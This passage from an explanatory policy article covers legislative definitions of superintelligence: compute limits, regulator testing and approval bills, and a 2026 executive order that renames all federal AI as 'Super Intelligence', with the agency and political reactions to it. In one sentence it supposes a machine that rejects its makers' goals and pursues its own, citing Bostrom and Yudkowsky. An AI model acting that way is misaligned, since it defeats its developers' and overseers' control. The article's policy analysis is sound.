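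The presumption solves a problem that the Statement leaves open, which is how to apply a ban during development, because inspectors can count chips and operations before a model is finished. But it also makes the prohibition very broad. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times as many operations as the draft allows, and no one thinks GPT-4 could have destroyed humanity. The limit would also need to fall as methods improved, or developers could eventually reach superintelligence without exceeding it.

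Other legislators rely on testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three recent proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and give it the power to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

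A regulator with that power does not have to decide whether a model is superintelligent. It can block a model that helps people make biological weapons even if the model does everything else badly, and approve one that outperforms everyone at law and medicine. The regulator still has to interpret "dangerous", which is also vague, but an evaluator can break it down into particular abilities and test for each, whereas a test of "most domains" first requires a list of all the domains. Testing still comes late, as MIRI complained about S. 2938, unless the regulator can also examine models during training and before companies use them internally.

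### "Super Intelligence" as the name for all AI

While legislators were debating what to ban, President Donald Trump gave the word a different meaning. In September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" made AI sound fake. Croxton (2026) pointed out at the time, in *'Super Intelligence'*, that the phrase already had an established meaning. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump also asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". The first received 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes.

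On 29 September he signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The stated reason is that today's systems do more than imitate human intelligence and far exceed what people had in mind when they first used the older term.

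The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That law, Title 15 of the United States Code, covers any "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives". The definition has no comparator or margin, and a system that does only one task can meet it. Super Intelligence under the order therefore includes spam filters, programs that recommend films, and the chess engine that failed every definition in the table above.

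Despite the phrase "human-defined objectives", the definition could still cover a machine that had rejected its makers' goals and adopted its own, which is the case that worries Bostrom and Yudkowsky most. The definition covers what a system *can* do, so such a machine would count if it was able to pursue goals that people gave it.

The name change does not alter anyone's legal obligations. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. It warns of later problems if federal terms diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own rules. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes the same problem for people who run AI compliance programmes.

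The law itself may still change. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose legislation that defines Super Intelligence, and to consider changing the statutory definition of AI. Inside the Suits, in its running log of the order's effects, *The government stops saying AI* (2026), calculated that the proposal was due on 28 November. Kratsios has to send the proposal to the president but doesn't have to publish it, and no public version seems to have appeared by early December. On 6 December, Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) still gave the Title 15 wording as the definition.

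Agencies have mostly complied, but unevenly. AI.gov, the administration's website on the subject, used "AI" 45 times on 2 October and not at all by 29 October, according to Inside the Suits. Giella found that a State Department page calls Pax Silica, a programme to strengthen supply chains for AI, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence, but half of the twelve projects it listed have "AI" in their names, including the Multi-agent AI Expert for Subsurface Reasoning and Optimization, or MAESTRO.

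Confusion over these terms could be more serious in policy than on a website. In November Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". Under the order's definition he was supporting the AI industry, but under the Statement's he was supporting what its signatories want to prohibit. Around the same time, Alexandr Wang of Meta warned that people could not control a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". If a federal official used the order's definition and called the Sanders and Casar bill a ban on super intelligence, the official would seem to be saying that it outlaws spam filters.

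Two other politicians have refused to adopt the president's term. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that is "close to, or has reached, the high bar of super ...". That would restore something like the older meaning, but Congress would still have to decide how high the bar is and how close to it a model must be.
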